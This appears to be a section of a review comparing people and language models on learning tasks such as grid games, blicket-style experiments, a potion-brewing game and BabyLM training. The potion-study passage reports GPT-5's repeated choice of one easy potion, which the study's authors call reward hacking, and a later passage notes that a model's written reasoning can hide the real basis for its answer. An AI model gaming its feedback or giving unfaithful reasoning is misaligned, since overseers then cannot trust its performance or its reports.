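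The model also chooses experiments by calculating which one should most change the probabilities it assigns to possible rules. If four rules are equally probable, a test provides 1 bit of information when two rules predict one result and two predict the other, 0.81 bits when the split is three to one, and none when all four agree. In the game Zendo, people were better at rejecting arrangements that broke the hidden rule than at recognising those that followed it. The combined model reproduced this pattern, but GPT-4 alone did not.

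The researchers compared the model's accuracy after each example with people's, using 100 of the list procedures that people had learned from examples. The model matched people's progress better than two alternatives did on 70 of the 100. One alternative used the same language model but considered all the examples at once, so the result supports the idea that people revise their hypotheses as they see more examples.

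GPT-4 alone could not solve these problems or match people's answers, but it is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about what current language models could do unaided. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided models trained to reason because they wanted many plausible hypotheses rather than one best answer. Their approach cannot learn concepts that the language model doesn't already understand. It is also unlikely to explain fast inferences that people cannot put into words, such as how much weight to give to sight and touch. They think networks trained by meta-learning explain such inferences better, and that people probably use both kinds of process.

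## People and AI systems tested on the same tasks

GPT-4 could not solve Piriyakulkij and colleagues' rule-learning problems by itself. Since then, developers have trained language models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and in 2026 several groups gave these reasoning models the same tasks as people. Newer systems have overtaken many of the models in these studies, so some of the gaps found between people and models may have since closed.

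### Learning unfamiliar video games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) compared reasoning models with 32 people who had each learned six simple video games in a brain scanner. The games take place on a grid, and players must work out the rules themselves. In one game, the player must take a key to a door without stepping into a hole, and can fill a hole by pushing a box into it. The screen shows only coloured squares with abstract symbols. Each game has nine levels, and later levels introduce new rules.

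The researchers tested eight models, five from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek. On every move, a model received text giving the colour and position of each object and its own earlier moves and reasoning. In the main condition, its instructions also described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. At least one model could make progress without this help. In a run with minimal instructions, DeepSeek V3.2 was not told which square it controlled. It moved up and inferred from the dark blue square's new position that it controlled that square.

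The main measure was the number of moves needed to win each level for the first time. The researchers compared each system's distribution of these numbers with people's on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 0.28 means a system's numbers typically differ from people's by a factor of e^0.28, or about 1.3.

| System | Distance from people | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
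| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| EMPA, a Bayesian agent | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, the least close reasoning model | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, model-free | 3.07 | 22 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, model-based | 3.22 | 25 |

EMPA, the Explore–Model–Plan Agent, approximates a posterior over all the rules that the games' programming language can express, and plans by simulating moves under the rules it has inferred. It starts with the basic kinds of object and interaction built in. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by playing which actions lead to reward, and it needs far more experience than a person does. Seven of the eight reasoning models came closer to people than EMPA did, but they also had general knowledge of games from their training text.

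These distances cover only the levels that a system won, so a system that wins just the easy levels can still have human-like times. People won 75% of all levels. DeepSeek V3.2 won 65%, the most of any reasoning model, EMPA won 64%, and the smallest Qwen model won 11%. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest to people in learning time, was not among the top three in levels won.

The procedure explains part of the gap between 75% and 65%. People moved on after 60 seconds whether or not they had won, while a model had to win a level twice in a row before trying the next. A model stuck on level three therefore failed levels four to nine without reaching them. The paper also gives success rates that seem to count only the levels reached, which average 87% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 76% for people. That comparison favours the model because it leaves out the later levels of games in which the model got stuck.

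People and models differed more after the first win. People needed a median of 32 moves when they won a level again, compared with 45 to 88 for the reasoning models. The models often replayed their first winning route exactly, even when a shorter one had appeared in their reasoning. Larger Qwen models did this less and the DeepSeek models almost never did, so replaying the first route is not a general trait of language models.

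Botos and colleagues also used the models' internal activity to predict people's brain activity. In visual areas, the strongest models' predictions correlated with the recordings at about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for deep reinforcement learning. This is little evidence that the models and people learn similarly, because the researchers recorded each model's activity before it had reasoned or chosen a move, and changing the hints or removing most of the game's history made little difference. They conclude that the models represent the current state of the game somewhat as people do, but don't claim the same about planning.

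### Finding a rule by experiment

Adults who watch demonstrations with a blicket detector often miss the rule that two objects must be present together. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (June 2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues asked whether adults do better when they choose their own tests. They gave 306 adults a similar machine and four objects, two of which were "nexioms". One nexiom was enough to turn the machine on under the "any" rule, while both had to be on it under the "all" rule.

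The nexioms could be any of 16 sets of objects, and with two possible rules there are 32 hypotheses. Suppose a learner first tests a nexiom by itself. Under the "any" rule, the machine turns on and nine hypotheses remain: the eight "any" hypotheses that include this object, and the "all" hypothesis in which it is the only nexiom. Under the "all" rule, the machine stays off and 23 hypotheses remain. The test therefore provides 1.8 bits of information under the "any" rule and 0.5 under the "all" rule. A lucky learner can still establish the "all" rule in three tests, by trying the right pair together and then each object alone, but adults who succeeded took about 11 tests.

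A third of the adults chose their own tests, and another third each watched the tests and results of one person from the first group. Both groups had the same evidence, but under the "all" rule, 69% of those who chose and 45% of those who watched named exactly the right objects. Everyone also picked from two rules that the researchers described at the end, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Of those who chose their tests, 82% picked the right rule, compared with 69% of those who watched, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of 51.

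The remaining adults proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. Only 12% of them named the right objects under the "all" rule. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people benefit from seeing the outcome of the test they chose. But this group did much worse than the people who only watched, so proposing one test and then seeing the result of another may have confused them.

Six language models also chose their own tests. The table shows how often adults and models found both the right objects and the right rule.

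| Learner | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

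Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models generally remained below "top human" performance on the "all" rule. The top humans were six people selected for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten their accuracy. GPT-5 succeeded more often than the average adult under both rules. When it succeeded under the "all" rule, it used slightly fewer tests than successful adults (10.4 against 11.2). Its 24 trials were six arrangements repeated four times, so they are less informative than 24 separate people would be. Most other models had the same difficulty with the "all" rule as adults, but more severely.

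A harder version of the task changes the rule partway through. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this version with two aids built by their company, Amigo AI: a plan of stages to follow, and a set of monitors that notified the model when a rule seemed to have stopped working. The plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitors kept the model from committing to the old rule too early. However, the researchers had written the idea of a rule change into one of the monitors, so the model did not have to come up with it.

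### Choosing what to learn

Outside the laboratory, people often set their own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. Each model played the game 50 times. Each of the six potions required two or four ingredients in a fixed order. On each of 144 trials, the player chose a potion, tried a recipe and found out whether it worked. The player then took a surprise test on all six potions.

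| Player | Correct while learning | Correct on the test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one easy potion and kept brewing it, so it got only a sixth of the test right in the median run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing one potion but usually failed to find its recipe. People's choices varied about as much as if they had been spread evenly over five potions. People often rehearsed the recipes in a regular cycle, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro did so to a similar extent. Even Gemini's runs were more alike than people were, with nearly all ending in a perfect test score while people's scores varied widely.

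Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as reward hacking, which means exploiting an easy way to get positive feedback. Whether it is a mistake depends on the goal. The instructions didn't ask the models to learn every recipe, and neither people nor models were told that a test was coming. The study therefore measures what a model does when it isn't given a goal, and a model that keeps brewing the same potion might learn all six if asked to.

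GPT-5's minimal reasoning effort does not explain the whole difference. When prompted to reason step by step, it still repeated its choice 98% of the time and scored 32% on the test. The later GPT-5.4, using medium effort and an online version of the game like the one people had played, scored 18%. The story around the task mattered more for some models. Claude's success while learning rose from 7% to 45% when the potions became acrobatic moves in a task with the same structure, so results from a single version of a task can misrepresent a model.

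In a second game, players filled nets with one kind of sea animal at a time and lost their progress if they switched. People tend to persist after switching has become the better choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B had a similar bias, GPT-5 persisted even longer, and Centaur switched too readily. Because the human data had been public, Molinaro and colleagues could not rule out that Gemini had learned the pattern from the data.

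### Gathering evidence and using it

A learner can fail by collecting poor evidence or by drawing the wrong conclusion from good evidence. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these failures with a four-button game. One button turns red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked in each round, and then names the biased one.

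All four buttons start at a probability of 25%. A red result multiplies the odds for the pressed button by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. One red therefore raises the pressed button to 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 3), or 38%. A second red raises it to 52%, and a green after that lowers it to 18%. The best strategy is to keep pressing the most probable available button and then name the most probable one, which succeeds in 67.8% of games.

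To measure how well players gathered evidence, the researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player collected. The amount by which this rate falls below 67.8% is the loss from poor sampling. Any further shortfall in the player's actual success rate is the loss from poor inference.

| Player | Loss from sampling | Loss from inference | Remaining success |
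|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | About 61% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | About 60% |

People were better at sampling (choosing which button to press), and the models were better at inference (working out what the results meant). GPT-5 mini, one of the best models, had about the same overall success as people. In eight models tested with both less and more reasoning, the extra reasoning reduced the loss from inference by 10.9 points and the loss from sampling by only 3.0. Some of the sampling gap may come from the format, because a model could waste a round by naming a blocked button, while the screen did not let people press one. Centaur performed near chance in this game, even though its training data came from human experiments.

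Models can share people's inconsistencies too. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a problem about a man and a woman at a hospital. One is a doctor and the other a nurse, and one of them has recently performed surgery. People and models both gave probabilities close to those Bayes' rule implied from their own estimates. But when someone else reasoned this way about men and women, both criticised that person's competence and morality, the models more strongly.

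The hospital problem was an easy test of Bayesian reasoning for the models. They almost always said that no nurses perform surgery, so the person who operated had to be the doctor, whatever the prior. The models' criticism of sexist remarks matches people's more closely, but they may have learned from human writing that such remarks are sexist. If so, they would reproduce people's judgement without the mental process behind it.

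### The difference in training data

Language models learn from at least ten thousand times as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on no more words than a child hears, with a limit of either 10 million or 100 million. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organisers want more efficient training methods and also models whose results are more likely to apply to people.

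The BabyLM challenge limits the number of words a model learns from, but not the computation it uses. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that a model may go through its text ten times. The 2025 challenge ranked models separately on language tasks and on how human-like they were. The winner on language tasks with 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of words to hide changed during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 edition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

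A model can be trained on as many words as a child hears without getting the same kind of language. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first challenge was suited to a child's development. The paper also cites a study in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar. Simplified speech may therefore not be what makes children efficient learners.

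In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with transcripts of the speech. When tested on 22 common words, the network picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that a network can learn the meanings of some words from a small part of one child's experience, though that is far from learning a language.

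Other differences would remain even if a model received every word a child hears. Children see and handle the things people talk about, and they choose what to look at. Parents respond to what children say and correct misunderstandings. Some BabyLM tracks have had models learn from images as well as text, or interact with a larger model, but these are limited substitutes. Evolution may also have given children useful inductive biases. A language model gets some of these benefits indirectly, because people who had them wrote its training text.

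Comparisons between children and models are therefore hard to interpret, whether the model succeeds or fails. A model that masters grammar after trillions of words does not show that a child could learn it from 100 million. If a model fails with 100 million words, the reason may be that it lacked everything else children have, so its failure does not show that children are born knowing grammar.

### Cultural technologies or models of thought

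Alison Gopnik and Eunice Yiu, who both worked on the nexiom study, go further and argue that because large models depend on human text, they are cultural technologies, like writing or libraries. As Alderete and colleagues summarise the argument, a model collects and passes on what people already know, while a child can discover new causes by acting on the world. Botos and colleagues, by contrast, call reasoning models "compelling computational accounts" of human learning and decision-making.

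GPT-5's success with the nexioms challenges the strictest version of Gopnik's view. The model could not have learned from any text which two of the four objects mattered, so it had to test them. But its training text probably included accounts of blicket experiments and plenty of advice about testing one thing at a time, so it may have learned the method from people and used it to discover something new.

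Gopnik's claim about where the models' abilities come from is better supported. But educated adults also learned much of what they know about experiments from other people, so a system that got its abilities from culture can still serve as a model of adult thought. Those cultural origins are a more serious problem for using a language model to explain how two-year-olds learn, because two-year-olds haven't read anything.

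### Equal scores and equal processes

If a person and a model get equal scores, the task does not require any ability that only one of them has, but the scores do not show that they solved it in the same way. In the four-button game, people and the model were almost equally successful but had opposite strengths, which the researchers could see only because they had measured sampling and inference separately.

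Even a detailed match between people's and models' answers can be misleading. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, gave language models from 2024 an iterated task like the one Lewandowsky and colleagues had used with people. The model receives the number of heads in ten coin flips and predicts the number in 100. A program then simulates ten flips of a coin with the predicted proportion of heads, and the model receives the new number of heads in the next round. If the model samples its answers from a posterior, they should eventually reveal its prior. In earlier studies of this kind, people's and models' answers had both clustered near 0% and 100%, as if people and models expected most coins to land the same way every time.

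A model that repeats the proportion it has just received would produce the same pattern. If a series starts with three heads in ten, the simulated flips might give two heads, then one, then none, after which every answer is zero. On average, 30% of such series end with all heads and 70% with none. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting number, which should make no difference in the long run if the model is sampling from a posterior. It made a large difference for GPT-4o mini, whose apparent prior was a product of the procedure, but none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers centred on 50%.

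Shah and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can omit the real basis for an answer or justify one already reached. Researchers can partly check the text against the model's internal activity. Guiomar and colleagues examined an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in a game where the evidence first favoured button C and later button A. With more reasoning, the model's internal activity moved from a pattern typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A. With less reasoning, it stayed close to the pattern for C. This agrees with what their model of its behaviour predicted, but the result comes from one game, and they did not alter the activity to see whether the choice would change.

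The video-game study compares systems that differ in a known way, as Shah and colleagues recommend. When Botos and colleagues turned off DeepSeek V3.2's written reasoning, the share of levels it won fell from 65% to 18%. If people also depend on reasoning in words, they should learn the games much less well while repeating a phrase aloud, which interferes with inner speech, than while tapping a steady rhythm. If both tasks affect them about equally, people probably learn the rules differently from the model.
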